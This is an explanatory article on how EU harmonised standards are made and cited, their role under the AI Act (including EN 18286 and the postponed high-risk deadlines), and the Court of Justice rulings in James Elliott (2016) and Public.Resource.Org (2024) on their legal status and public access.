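# James Elliott (2016) and Public.Resource.Org (2024): harmonised standards as EU law and the AI Act

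## How EU product law and the AI Act use private standards

Many products sold in the European Union, including toys, lifts and medical devices, must meet safety requirements that EU legislation states only in general terms. Most of the technical detail comes from *harmonised standards*. A harmonised standard is a European standard that a recognised standards body writes at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive, to support a particular EU law. These bodies are private. The two that matter most for artificial intelligence are CEN and CENELEC, whose members are national standards organisations such as DIN in Germany. A third, ETSI, works on telecommunications.

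Harmonised standards are voluntary, but a manufacturer that follows one normally benefits from a legal presumption that its product complies with the law. In James Elliott (2016), the EU Court of Justice held that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law, and in Public.Resource.Org (2024) it held that the Commission must give the public access to four such standards. Both cases concerned ordinary goods, but the same system now supports the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, where the standards have to protect fundamental rights as well as health and safety.

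### From request to citation

The division of labour between legislation and standards dates from 1985. Earlier European legislation tried to set the technical details of products in the law itself, which was slow. Under the policy known as the New Approach, legislation contains only "essential requirements", the general safety or other requirements a product must meet, and harmonised standards supply the technical details. The European Commission described the arrangement this way in February 2026, in its reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in the EU institutions.

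Regulation 1025/2012 on European standardisation now governs the steps. EN 18286 was the first standard to complete them for the AI Act. It covers the quality management system that Article 17 of the Act requires of providers, the companies that develop high-risk AI systems and put them on the market. A quality management system is the set of procedures, responsibilities and records a company uses to keep its AI systems within the law.

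The process starts when the Commission sends a standardisation request (formerly a "mandate") to one or more standards bodies under Article 10 of the regulation. A body may decline the request. CEN and CENELEC accepted a first request for AI standards in 2023, and the Commission replaced it two years later. The replacement, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), lists subjects and a deadline, and also sets out pages of conditions on definitions, references to other standards and how each clause must relate to the Act.

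CEN and CENELEC gave the drafting to JTC 21, a joint committee they had set up in June 2021. National standards organisations appoint its experts, and Commission officials attend as observers without a vote. The Commission holds that it may check drafts against the law but may not interfere with their technical content, though the line between the two is not always sharp. For example, the Commission judged an existing international standard for AI management systems, ISO/IEC 42001, unsuitable for Article 17 because its concept of risk and overall objective differ from those of the Act, although adopting it would presumably have saved time. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 paper from the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, explains that international AI standards tend to deal with risks to the objectives of the organisation using AI, whereas the Act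 is about risks to individuals.

A finished draft goes to public enquiry, where any interested party may comment, including the 17 organisations with partner or liaison status in JTC 21. Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* lists the European Trade Union Confederation and Equinet, the network of equality bodies, among them. The draft of EN 18286 came out on 30 October 2025, according to *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation* by the law firm CMS. CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication later that month.

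At that point EN 18286 did not yet give a presumption of conformity. The Commission first had to assess whether the standard met the terms of the request and satisfied the legal requirements it aimed to cover. Every standard under the request has an Annex Z that matches its clauses to provisions of the Act, which makes the comparison easier. For AI the Commission chose to rely on its own staff rather than outside consultants, but planned to use the consultants' checklist. Under that checklist, among other things, a standard must leave no room for arbitrary choices and its tests must be reproducible.

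After a favourable assessment, the Commission cites the standard by publishing its number and title, but not its text, in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette. For instance, when the European Commission (2026) cited standards on digital product passports, the annex to its decision was a six-line table with entries such as "EN 18219:2026 Digital product passport – Unique identifiers". It later cited EN 18286 on 14 October 2026, in Implementing Decision 2026/2274.

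Once a standard is cited, a product that meets it is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers, but no others. This is called the *presumption of conformity*. The Commission told the Ombudsman that manufacturers relying on cited standards are "automatically deemed compliant". That slightly overstates the effect, because a supervisory authority can still show that a particular product breaks the law, although the burden of proof shifts to the authority.

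A member state or the European Parliament can also challenge the standard itself, under Article 11 of Regulation 1025/2012. It may lodge a formal objection if it considers that the standard does not entirely satisfy the requirements. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. Companies, civil society groups and people harmed by a product cannot start this procedure themselves and have to persuade a government or the Parliament to start it.

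### Why a voluntary standard is hard to avoid

A company may ignore a harmonised standard and prove compliance in some other way. It then has to work out for itself what a phrase like "an appropriate level of accuracy" requires, assemble the evidence, and risk the authorities disagreeing. A competitor that follows the standard avoids most of this, so a small firm without a legal department has little practical choice but to follow it too. The Commission told the Ombudsman that the main users of harmonised standards are private-sector organisations that want the legal certainty provided by the presumption of conformity. Some EU laws give manufacturers a second incentive by letting them check their own products if they have applied harmonised standards and requiring an outside assessor if they have not.

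The company usually has to buy the text of the standard. Experts who contribute to a draft assign the exploitation rights to CEN and CENELEC for the benefit of the national members, which sell the standard. DIN (2026) charged at least 149.80 euros even for the draft of EN 18286. That is a trivial sum for a software company, but less so for a journalist, or for someone who has lost out on a job because of an AI system and wants to know what rules its provider followed. Standards also often refer to other standards that the reader must buy. The dispute in Public.Resource.Org grew out of this practice of selling standards.

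### What the AI Act leaves to standards

The AI Act places its most detailed requirements on *high-risk AI systems*. Some of these are products, or safety components of products, that existing EU safety legislation covers, such as AI in robot-assisted surgery. Others are used for purposes listed in Annex III to the Act. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, gives CV-sorting software, exam scoring and credit scoring as examples. Articles 9 to 15 set essential requirements for all high-risk systems on risk management, data, technical documentation, logging, transparency, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 40 attaches the usual presumption of conformity to harmonised standards.

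The Commission's request names ten subjects for standards. Eight correspond to Articles 9, 10 and 12 to 15, including three for Article 15. The other two are quality management (Article 17) and conformity assessment (Article 43), the procedure for checking a system before it goes on the market. Technical documentation (Article 11) has no standard of its own, and the other standards must cover it between them. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission gave the range as Articles 10 to 15, but the request also includes Article 9.

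These standards may leave some decisions to providers. On accuracy, the request calls for specifications that make providers select, declare and reliably measure suitable metrics. The Joint Research Centre doubted that any standard could prescribe metrics and thresholds for every high-risk system, and expected general rules on how to choose them instead. It took a similar view of human oversight. A provider of recruitment software could therefore apply the standard in full and still decide for itself how many wrong rejections to tolerate, as long as it made and documented that decision as the standard prescribes.

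The AI Act extends the presumption of conformity to requirements that also protect fundamental rights. Harmonised standards have mostly dealt with physical safety, health and the environment, where engineers can measure the force on a guard rail or the lead in a paint. Article 10 of the Act, by contrast, obliges providers to examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and a provider that applies a cited standard on data will be presumed to have done this properly. The request requires standards that help to eliminate or minimise risks to the rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. It also instructs CEN and CENELEC to gather expertise in fundamental rights and data protection, and to report on how they have ensured conformity with the law in both areas. The Joint Research Centre regarded fundamental rights as a new element compared with existing product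 safety standards. Critics dispute whether private committees should write such rules at all, and who should sit on them, and in November 2026 the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness in the drafting.

If the standards bodies fail, Article 41 lets the Commission adopt *common specifications*, technical rules of its own that carry the same presumption. The Commission must first have requested a standard, and one of four conditions must be met: the bodies refused the request, they missed the deadline, the standards do not comply with the request, or the standards do not sufficiently address fundamental rights concerns. There must also be no cited standard covering the requirements, and none expected within a reasonable period. The deadline condition has been met since 2025, but the Commission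 said in February 2026 that it was not planning any common specifications. It said it might issue guidance to fill the gaps and would reconsider if the finished standards proved unsatisfactory.

Applying a standard can also change who checks a system. For most uses in Annex III, the provider carries out the check itself, with or without standards. For biometric systems, such as those for remote identification or emotion recognition, Article 43(1) lets a provider that has applied harmonised standards or common specifications for the essential requirements choose between an internal check and an assessment by a *notified body*, an independent assessor that a member state has designated. The provider must use the notified body if it has applied them only in part or not at all, or if neither standards nor common specifications exist. When police, immigration or asylum authorities are to use the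 system, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body.

The 2026 amendments to the Act did not change that paragraph, but they rewrote Article 43(3), on AI in regulated products. Some manufacturers can avoid third-party assessment under their own sector's law by applying harmonised standards. Under the official text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), they keep this option but may use it only if they have also applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the essential requirements of the AI Act.

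EN 18286 helps with neither route. Both depend on standards for the essential requirements in Section 2 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, whereas EN 18286 covers the quality management system required by Article 17, which is in Section 3. A biometrics company with an excellent quality management system would still need a notified body. There is also some doubt about whether EN 18286 confers a presumption of conformity with Article 17, because for high-risk systems Article 40(1) refers only to the requirements in Section 2. The legislature seems to have assumed that the presumption extends further, since a passage it added to Article 40(2) in 2026 mentions a presumption of conformity with both Sections 2 and 3.

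### Missed deadlines and the postponement

The May 2023 request set a deadline of April 2025. JTC 21 had to begin before the Act's text was final, and in 2024 the Joint Research Centre reported that JTC 21's experts were struggling to agree on which new documents to write and what each should cover. CEN and CENELEC notified the Commission of significant delays that September. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their level of detail, their scope and how they fitted together. A new request in June 2025 moved the deadline to 31 August, less than ten weeks later. CEN and CENELEC missed that date too (European Parliamentary Research Service, *AI Act*, 2025, updated October 2026).

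National members of CEN and CENELEC ordinarily comment and vote on a draft at the enquiry stage, then hold a formal vote on the revised text. In October 2025 the two organisations decided to let AI standards be published directly after a favourable enquiry vote, and they assigned a small group of experts to the most delayed drafts. Comments can change a draft considerably, and without the formal vote the national members cannot accept or reject the final version. A small drafting group also gives most of the committee less influence over the wording. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) still promised "comprehensive, inclusive, and high-quality" standards, while Prickett, in *First standard for EU AI Act targets quality management regime*, reported that speed was clearly a priority. EN 18286 went from enquiry to adoption in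 a little over eight months.

That was too late for the Act's original timetable, under which the high-risk rules would have applied from 2 August 2026 to the uses in Annex III and a year later to AI in regulated products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Its recitals cite the late standards as a reason, along with delays in setting up national authorities. The final vote in Parliament was 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026).

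The Commission had proposed that the rules start to apply six or twelve months after it confirmed that standards and other compliance tools were available, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The start of public-law obligations would then have depended in part on the progress of a private committee. The Council and Parliament rejected this mechanism in favour of fixed dates. The obligations will now apply on those dates whether or not the standards are ready, and if they are not, providers will have to manage without the presumption of conformity. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, dismisses the changes as more cosmetic than real and considers that Brussels has only gained time.

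In February 2026 the Commission said it had cited no AI Act standard. It has since cited EN 18286, which appears to be the only one cited as of December 2026. The other standards for high-risk systems were still in development in late October. By October the Commission had not yet issued a request for standards on general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. It points providers of these models to a code of practice, which does not confer a presumption of conformity. The request for the high-risk standards expires on 28 February 2027, nine months before the first of the new application dates, so the Commission will probably have to extend or replace it again.

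## James Elliott v Irish Asphalt (2016)

In 2004 an Irish builder, James Elliott Construction, bought crushed rock from Irish Asphalt to lay under the floors of a youth centre in Ballymun, Dublin. After the centre was finished, cracks in the floors and ceilings made it unusable. James Elliott accepted responsibility, spent 1.5 million euros on repairs, and in June 2008 sought compensation from Irish Asphalt. The dispute led to *James Elliott Construction Limited v Irish Asphalt Limited* (2016), in which the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled for the first time on the legal status of harmonised standards.

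The Irish High Court found in 2011 that pyrite in the rock had caused the damage. Pyrite is an iron sulphide that can swell when exposed to air and moisture. Tests showed that rock taken from the building did not meet the Irish standard for such aggregates, particularly on sulphur content. Irish law implies terms into sales by a business that the goods are of merchantable quality and fit for their purpose, and the court held that Irish Asphalt had breached both.

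The case involved EU law because the Irish standard was the national version of a harmonised standard, EN 13242:2002. CEN had written it under a 1998 mandate from the Commission to support Directive 89/106 on construction products, and the Commission cited it in March 2003. For total sulphur, it prescribed a test from another CEN standard, one the Commission had never requested. Irish Asphalt's appeal failed on the points of Irish law in December 2014, but the Irish Supreme Court had doubts about the EU law and asked the Court of Justice for a *preliminary ruling*, which is an answer to a national court's question about the meaning or validity of EU law.

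The Supreme Court first asked whether the Court of Justice could interpret a harmonised standard. Its second question was whether a breach could be proved only by the prescribed test, carried out when the rock was produced or supplied. It then asked whether a judge had to presume that rock made to the standard was merchantable. Finally, it asked whether the implied terms were inapplicable because Ireland had not notified them to the Commission as technical rules. A yes to any of the last three questions could have overturned the builder's victory.

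### How the Court found jurisdiction

Article 267 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) lets the Court of Justice interpret "acts of the institutions, bodies, offices or agencies of the Union". CEN, a non-profit association under Belgian law, is none of these. The Court relied on two older judgments, *Sevince* (1990) and *Deutsche Shell* (1993), to hold in paragraph 34 that it may also interpret other bodies' acts if those acts are "by their nature measures implementing or applying an act of EU law". If the Court could not interpret such acts, courts in different member states might read the same rule differently. The Court can interpret a measure even if it is not binding (paragraph 35).

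The two precedents are only loosely comparable to *James Elliott*. Dingemann and Kottmann (2020), in *Legal Opinion On the European System of Harmonised Standards*, point out that both concerned bodies set up under treaties with non-EU countries, such as the Association Council with Turkey. Such bodies' measures become EU law automatically, whereas a standard has no effect in EU law until the Commission cites it. The Court had not applied this reasoning to a private association before.

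In paragraphs 36 to 41, the Court explains how the standard implements the directive. The standard puts the essential requirements into technical terms, and products that benefit from the presumption of conformity may bear the CE marking and circulate throughout the Union. Member states may not impose additional requirements on them, and in 2014 the Court had ruled against Germany for doing so. The Court's main conclusion, in paragraph 40, is that the standard "forms part of EU law", because whether the presumption applies to a given product depends on what the standard requires.

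The standard's voluntary status made no difference to the Court because the standard still has legal effects (paragraph 42). Its private authorship did not matter either, because the Court considered the standard "a necessary implementation measure" that the essential requirements strictly govern and that the Commission initiates, manages and monitors (paragraph 43). As evidence, the Court cited the mandate, which required CEN to have its work programme accepted, submit any additions for analysis, report every year and present its final drafts to the Commission for confirmation (paragraphs 44 and 45). The Court added that the Commission can sue member states that disregard harmonised standards (paragraph 46).

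Paragraph 43 rather overstates how much the directive had settled. Dingemann and Kottmann explain that the directive set essential requirements for finished buildings and left the requirements for individual products to the standards. A rule that buildings must be stable, for example, is not enough to determine how much sulphur the rock beneath them may contain.

That feature was specific to construction law, but the Court did not rely on it. Volpato (2017), in *The harmonized standards before the ECJ*, sees no reason to limit the ruling to construction, and Dingemann and Kottmann agree. They also conclude that it does not extend to standards the Commission has declined to cite. On this reasoning, the AI standard EN 18286 presumably became part of EU law when the Commission cited it, while JTC 21's other drafts remain outside it.

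### The Advocate General's bolder Opinion

Nine months before the judgment, Advocate General Campos Sánchez-Bordona, who advised the Court on the case, had reached the same result with a more direct argument. In his Opinion, as Volpato recounts, he argued that harmonised standards should count as acts of the Union's own institutions or bodies. The Court would have had jurisdiction if the legislature had written the technical details into the directive, and he thought that leaving them to CEN should not take that jurisdiction away. He also stressed the Commission's control before and after the drafting, and CEN's legal and financial ties to the EU. He called the arrangement a "controlled" legislative delegation to a private body.

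The Court used much of the same material, but it did not attribute the standard to an EU institution or speak of delegation. The difference matters for public access. Medzmariashvili, in *Opening the ECJ's Door to Harmonised European Standards*, argued before the judgment that if standards are acts of the EU, the public should be able to read them free of charge. The Advocate General had remarked that a duty to publish them "would have a very significant impact on the European standardisation system". The Court did not have to decide the question of free access in 2016, but it arose again in Public.Resource.Org.

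### What the ruling meant for the contract claim

The Court of Justice could interpret the standard, but it gave the standard very little role in the Irish case. Directive 89/106 removes obstacles to trade by harmonising the rules for putting construction products on the market, and it leaves the proof of a breach of contract to national law. The standard therefore did not bind the Irish courts on how to test the rock or when the rock had to comply (paragraphs 48 to 53). They could rely on tests of rock taken from the finished building.

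The presumption of conformity did not help the supplier either. Its purpose is to let products circulate freely, so a judge need not presume that goods made to the standard are merchantable or fit for purpose under national sales law (paragraphs 54 to 61). Ireland also did not have to notify its implied terms to the Commission, because they apply to sales of all kinds of goods and are not technical specifications for a product (paragraphs 63 to 72). The Court did not need to answer two further questions, including whether the standard set a limit for sulphur at all. It thus established its power to interpret harmonised standards without having to interpret any of the technical content.

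A supplier whose product meets a cited standard can therefore still owe damages to a customer. Cuccuru, in *The Public and Private Sides of Harmonized Standards*, considers such a strict separation of standards from contract law too formalistic. Contracts refer to standards, and judges and their experts use them to interpret vague terms such as "merchantable", so goods that fail their industry's accepted standard will probably fail the legal test too. But Cuccuru also sees a good reason for the separation, because without it standards bodies could in effect set national contract law.

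### Narrow and broad readings of "part of EU law"

In an August 2020 opinion for the German Federal Ministry for Economic Affairs and Energy, Dingemann and Kottmann of the law firm Redeker argue that the Court called the standard "part of EU law" only to establish its jurisdiction to give preliminary rulings. If standards were EU law in the full sense, the EU would have to translate them into all its official languages, give reasons for them and publish their text in the Official Journal. They would also take precedence over conflicting national law, which is hard to reconcile with the Court's answers on the Irish sales terms.

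Some later decisions support this reading. In February 2018 the Court again described a standard, this time on diesel fuel, as the work of CEN, not of an EU body. In September 2018 the German Federal Administrative Court held that the standard in James Elliott was binding only in the sense that complying with it gives rise to the presumption.

These arguments show convincingly that a harmonised standard is not legislation, but the phrase in paragraph 40 may still have meaning outside Article 267. The Court based the phrase on the presumption of conformity, which affects what products reach the market whether or not anyone asks for a preliminary ruling. The inconvenient consequences are also a weaker objection than they seem, because the Court can accept one without accepting them all. In 2024 it relied on the same phrase in a dispute about public access to documents.

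Academic commentators have mostly read the judgment more broadly. In *How Failing Aggregates Brought About a Landmark Decision of the CJEU*, Klinger and Senden (2017) derive from it a general test for when private rules become part of EU law. The rules must be closely connected to a legislative act that limits the private body's powers, the delegating authority must be strongly involved in drafting them, and the public must have access to them. Klinger and Senden treat publication in the Official Journal as meeting the last condition, but citing a standard there does not make its text public.

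Van Cleynenbreugel and Demoulin (2017), in *The EP's 'European Standards' Resolution in the wake of James Elliott Construction*, overstate the judgment when they write that the Court assimilated harmonised standards to acts of the EU institutions. They cite paragraph 34, which is about acts of bodies that are not EU institutions. Cuccuru makes a better case for a broad reading. He argues that it would be odd if the Court could interpret a standard as part of EU law but not review its validity, for instance where the drafters had broken the rules on consulting social stakeholders. But the judgment does not deal with validity, and Cuccuru accepts that the question remains open.

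### Do harmonised standards breach the Meroni doctrine?

The Advocate General's word "delegation" raises the older problem of how much power an institution may delegate. In *Meroni* (1958), an Italian steel company challenged levies under a scrap-metal scheme. The High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the Commission, had entrusted the running of the scheme to private-law bodies. The Court held, in what is now called the *Meroni doctrine*, that an institution may delegate clearly defined executive powers under its supervision but not a wide discretion, because that would shift responsibility for policy choices and upset the balance between the institutions.

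The Court relaxed the doctrine in the *Short Selling* case of 2014. It allowed ESMA, the EU's financial markets authority, to restrict certain trades because legislation laid down the conditions and the courts could review its decisions. But ESMA is a public body that the EU legislature created, so the more lenient approach may not extend to a private association.

Whether there is any delegation to CEN is disputed. Dingemann and Kottmann say there is none, because standards bodies may refuse a request, as happened with medical devices in June 2020, and manufacturers need not apply the resulting standards. This is partly right, since CEN needs nobody's permission to write a standard. But the technical choices in a cited standard also determine which products member states must admit to their markets, and a private association could not give them that effect on its own.

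If this is delegation, its legality depends on how much discretion the drafters have and who supervises them. Volpato reports the objection that essential requirements are often too vague to guide the drafters and that nobody supervises the drafters adequately. The judgment does not mention Meroni, but Volpato takes the words "strictly governed" in paragraph 43 as a sign that the Court may consider the framework adequate. Volpato also regards the Court's new ability to interpret harmonised standards as a step towards the judicial review that the Meroni doctrine demands. This view is plausible for sulphur in rock, where the choice is largely technical, but less so where drafters have to decide how much risk people should bear. Critics now raise that objection against the AI standards.

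The strength of the objection to delegation therefore depends largely on what the Commission does before it cites a standard. If it examines the substance and takes responsibility for it, the decision that gives the standard legal effect is its own, and there is little delegation to object to. Advocate General Medina later came close to this view in Public.Resource.Org. According to KAN's *EU Advocate General calls for free availability of harmonised technical standards*, she described citation as the step by which the Commission turns a draft into EU law. If the Commission checks only the form, a private committee's choices acquire legal effect without any public body having judged them. Dingemann and Kottmann want the check to remain largely formal, so that the Commission does not redo the committee's work. Their position is consistent, but it leaves the system open to legal challenge if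 a court rejects their view that there is no delegation.

### Who can challenge a standard or its citation

A direct action against a standard itself is probably impossible. Article 263 TFEU allows the EU courts to annul acts of EU institutions and bodies, and Volpato infers that standards fall outside it because the Court did not attribute them to any institution. However, the General Court, the EU's lower court, stated in *Global Garden Products Italy* (2017) that Commission decisions to cite a standard are open to annulment.

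| Who | Route | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Party to a national case | Reference on the meaning of a cited standard (Article 267) | Available since James Elliott, if the national court refers the question |
| Party to a national case | Reference on the validity of the standard itself | Open, according to Cuccuru |
| Party to a national case | Reference on the validity of the citation | Available in principle, because citation is an act of the Commission |
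| Member state | Annulment of a citation or of a refusal to cite (Article 263) | Available without proof that the decision affects it |
| Member state | Action for failure to act if the Commission delays (Article 265) | Available after a formal call to act and a two-month wait |
| Company or individual | Annulment of a citation | Closed to ordinary market participants, according to Dingemann and Kottmann |
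| Standards body | Annulment of a citation or of a refusal to cite | Doubtful, according to Dingemann and Kottmann |

Companies and individuals must normally show "direct and individual concern", meaning that the decision affects them differently from everyone else. This is difficult because a citation affects all manufacturers of a product alike. The Treaty also has an easier test for regulatory acts that need no implementing measures, and a company could try to argue that a citation meets it. Someone injured by a product will in practice need a national case that depends on the standard, and a judge willing to refer the question.

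Compensation from the EU is no easier to obtain. Dingemann and Kottmann conclude that the EU is not liable for errors in the standard itself. It could be liable for the Commission's own decisions, such as a citation, but claimants could rarely prove causation and a sufficiently serious breach of law.

Cuccuru doubts that many questions of interpretation will reach the Court, because technical specifications tend to be precise and often mathematical. That description suits limits on sulphur better than it would suit a standard on the human oversight of AI systems.

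### Reactions to the judgment

CEN and CENELEC wanted to keep the existing system. In a position paper that van Cleynenbreugel and Demoulin summarise, they warned that references could overload the Court and doubted that it had the technical expertise for them. They also offered to give the Commission technical interpretations to use in court, so that the judges would have the "correct" interpretation. Cuccuru objects that the drafters' expertise does not entitle them to the final say, since the interpretation of EU law is a matter for the Court.

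The European Parliament sided with the standards bodies in a resolution adopted on 4 July 2017 by 629 votes to 34, with 33 abstentions, according to its *European standards*. In the resolution, which a committee had proposed in the *Report on European Standards* (2017), Parliament stressed that standards "cannot be seen as EU law", since the legislator should set levels of protection for health, safety and the environment.

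The resolution never mentions James Elliott, and van Cleynenbreugel and Demoulin suggest that Parliament was implicitly rejecting the judgment. An amendment by the German MEP Andreas Schwab makes this more likely. It would have denied that standards are "a necessary implementing measure of EU law", which is almost the wording of paragraph 43 of the judgment (Parltrack, *3 Amendments of Andreas SCHWAB related to 2016/2274(INI)*). However, a parliamentary resolution cannot overturn the Court's interpretation of the Treaty. The resolution also goes further than Dingemann and Kottmann, who cite it in support of their narrow reading but accept that standards are part of EU law for the purposes of Article 267.

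*The use of standards in legislation and policies* (2018), by the environmental campaign group ECOS, called for effective legislative and judicial control over the development of standards.

The Commission treated the judgment as a reason to tighten its checks. In its communication *Harmonised standards* of 22 November 2018, it inferred an obligation to follow the drafting thoroughly and to assess the results, including whether the process had been inclusive. Paragraph 43 of the judgment describes the Commission's control but imposes no new duty, and Regulation 1025/2012 already required an assessment before citation. Dingemann and Kottmann argue that the judgment did not require stricter checks and that the regulation does not provide for a comprehensive review of inclusiveness at that stage.

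The Commission nevertheless changed its procedures. From mid-2018 it used a new system of outside consultants to help it assess drafts. Its standardisation requests became more detailed and for the first time had expiry dates, as the request for AI standards does. It also began citing standards through implementing decisions in the L series of the Official Journal, which carries legislation, instead of through notices in the C series, which carries information. This made the Commission's responsibility more visible but did not create a new right to sue, because the courts look at an act's legal effects, not its form.

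The stricter procedures also had drawbacks. The Commission already had a backlog of standards that it had not cited after negative assessments, and in 2017 it agreed with the standards bodies on a plan to reduce the backlog. Dingemann and Kottmann report that when the Commission consulted stakeholders in 2019, most criticised the new consultant system and the new formats for requests and citations, often as too cumbersome. In January 2020 CEN and CENELEC listed a series of standards that the Commission had still not cited even though its consultants had assessed them favourably.

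## Public.Resource.Org v Commission (2024)

In September 2018 two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards. Public.Resource.Org, based in Sebastopol, California, publishes laws online along with the technical codes they refer to, and Right to Know, based in Dublin, campaigns for access to official information. Both relied on Regulation 1049/2001, which gives EU citizens and residents a right of access to documents that the Parliament, the Council or the Commission holds. The right covers documents an institution has received as well as those it has written, so the organisations could request standards that CEN had drafted.

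Three of the four standards support the Toy Safety Directive (2009/48). EN 71-4:2013 covers chemistry sets, EN 71-5:2015 covers other chemical toys, and EN 71-12:2013 covers N-nitrosamines, a group of mostly carcinogenic substances that can occur in rubber toys such as balloons. The fourth, EN 12472:2005+A1:2009, supports the REACH Regulation on chemicals (1907/2006). It describes how to simulate wear and corrosion on coated items, such as jewellery, before testing how much nickel they release.

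The Commission refused, citing the standards bodies' copyright and seeing no overriding public interest in disclosure (Verfassungsblog, 2024). The General Court upheld the refusal on 14 July 2021 (T-185/19), and the two organisations appealed. On 5 March 2024 the Grand Chamber of the Court of Justice, a panel of fifteen judges for important cases, set aside that judgment and annulled the Commission's decision (C-588/21 P).

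### The test for disclosure

Article 4(2) of Regulation 1049/2001 requires an institution to refuse access to a document if disclosure would undermine certain interests, unless there is "an overriding public interest in disclosure". The protected interests include the commercial interests of a person or company, including intellectual property. Applicants normally have to identify the overriding public interest, and the EU courts had usually held that a general appeal to transparency was not enough.

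The General Court found for the Commission on both points. It held that the Commission only had to look for objective and consistent evidence of copyright, and it accepted that the standards were original enough to qualify. Free copies would also have hurt CEN and its national members, which sell the standards. CEN and more than a dozen of those members had joined the case on the Commission's side. The General Court considered the applicants' public interest arguments too general. It gave more weight to keeping the standardisation system working, and observed that *James Elliott* had not invalidated the practice of publishing only references.

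### How the Grand Chamber found an overriding public interest

The Grand Chamber considered the public interest in disclosure without deciding whether disclosure would harm anyone's commercial interests. It started, in paragraph 70, from the holding in *James Elliott* that a cited harmonised standard forms part of EU law because of its legal effects.

In paragraphs 72 and 73, the Court relied on the Commission's central role in the standardisation system, as it had in James Elliott (2016), and counted the Commission's funding of standardisation work as part of that role.

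The Court then addressed the presumption of conformity (paragraphs 74 to 76). It accepted that the standards are generally voluntary, but considered that proving compliance in other ways, such as through an individual expert's report, may be difficult or even impossible because of the cost and administrative effort. It cited *Fra.bo* (2012), in which a private German body's certificates in practice determined which copper pipe fittings could be sold. Anyone who wants to challenge the presumption must show that the product does not meet the standard or that the standard is defective. Both require reading the standard, so a parent who suspects that a chemistry set is dangerous would need access to EN 71-4.

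The Court concluded in paragraph 80 that all four standards form part of EU law. It added in paragraph 81 that the rule of law, one of the founding values in Article 2 of the Treaty on European Union, requires free access to EU law so that people can find out their rights and obligations. This access must also allow the people a law protects to check whether those with duties under it are complying. A harmonised standard may specify these rights and duties, and people may need it to check whether a particular product complies with the law (paragraph 82).

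The Court of Justice also relied on the principles of transparency and openness (paragraphs 83 and 84) and found an overriding public interest in disclosing the four standards (paragraph 85). It held that the General Court had therefore made an error of law, and that the Commission should have recognised this interest when it refused the request (paragraphs 86 to 89).

Article 4(2) seems to call for a comparison between the public interest and the commercial harm, but the judgment contains almost none. The Court did not ask how much income the standards bodies would lose or whether they could replace it. Once a standard counts as law in this sense, disclosure seems to follow whatever the loss. The reasoning also does not depend on anything specific to toys or nickel, so the Commission would presumably have to disclose any other cited harmonised standard it holds.

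The judgment also weakens Dingemann and Kottmann's narrow reading of *James Elliott*, because the Court has now drawn a consequence from the phrase "part of EU law" that is unrelated to its own jurisdiction. But the Court did not order the translation or the publication in the Official Journal that they had warned of.

### The nickel standard and the cigarette case

Manufacturers must use the nickel standard, whereas toy makers may ignore the three EN 71 toy standards and prove safety in another way. REACH limits how much nickel may escape from items that touch the skin for long periods. If such an item has a coating, the coating must keep the release below 0.5 micrograms per square centimetre per week for at least two years of normal use. REACH provides that CEN's standards "shall be used" as the test methods, and EN 12472 sets out how to simulate the two years of wear. The Court therefore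 treated this standard as mandatory in paragraphs 78 and 79.

The Court had already faced the further problem of mandatory standards that the public cannot read, in *Stichting Rookpreventie Jeugd* (C-160/20, 2022). The EU's tobacco directive limits the tar, nicotine and carbon monoxide in cigarette smoke and requires laboratories to measure them by ISO standards. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, is a private body that sells its standards. A Dutch foundation against youth smoking objected that the ISO method understates what people inhale. Filters have tiny holes that let in clean air when a machine smokes the cigarette, but a smoker's fingers and lips partly cover them. The foundation and other organisations asked the Dutch authorities to act against filter cigarettes that exceed the limits in actual use.

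The Court held that the directive was valid even though the Official Journal had never published the ISO standards. However, such standards bind the public generally only if the Official Journal has published the standards themselves (paragraph 48). They do bind tobacco companies, because those companies can obtain the official text through the national standards bodies. The Dutch court therefore had to assess the measurement method without holding the foundation to the ISO standards.

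In Public.Resource.Org the Court cited this ruling as authority that *harmonised* standards may be relied on against individuals in general only if the Official Journal has published them (paragraph 71). That extends the earlier ruling somewhat, because the earlier ruling concerned international standards that a directive had made compulsory. The nickel standard is a close parallel. A jewellery maker has to use CEN's test, but a customer with a nickel allergy could argue that it does not bind her because the EU has never published it.

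The position for the toy standards is less clear. If paragraph 71 applies to them in full, a company could not rely on an unpublished standard against an injured child. Yet paragraph 76 says that anyone challenging the presumption of conformity must show a breach of the standard or a defect in it, which assumes that the presumption applies against outsiders. The Court did not explain how to reconcile the two paragraphs, and did not need to, because the case was only about access to the documents.

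### The copyright question the Court left open

Advocate General Medina had proposed a more radical solution. In her Opinion of June 2023, she argued that the General Court should have asked whether the law can be copyrighted at all. Harmonised standards are indispensable for applying EU legislation and have legal effects, so in her view they should not in principle be protected by copyright. She added that even if copyright did apply, free access to the law would take precedence over it.

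The Court adopted only the conclusion about access. The appellants' first ground of appeal concerned copyright, but the Court upheld their second ground and found it unnecessary to decide the first. This avoided a ruling with consequences well beyond document requests. If harmonised standards had no copyright, anyone could reprint and sell them, and the national members of CEN and CENELEC would lose the legal basis for their licences.

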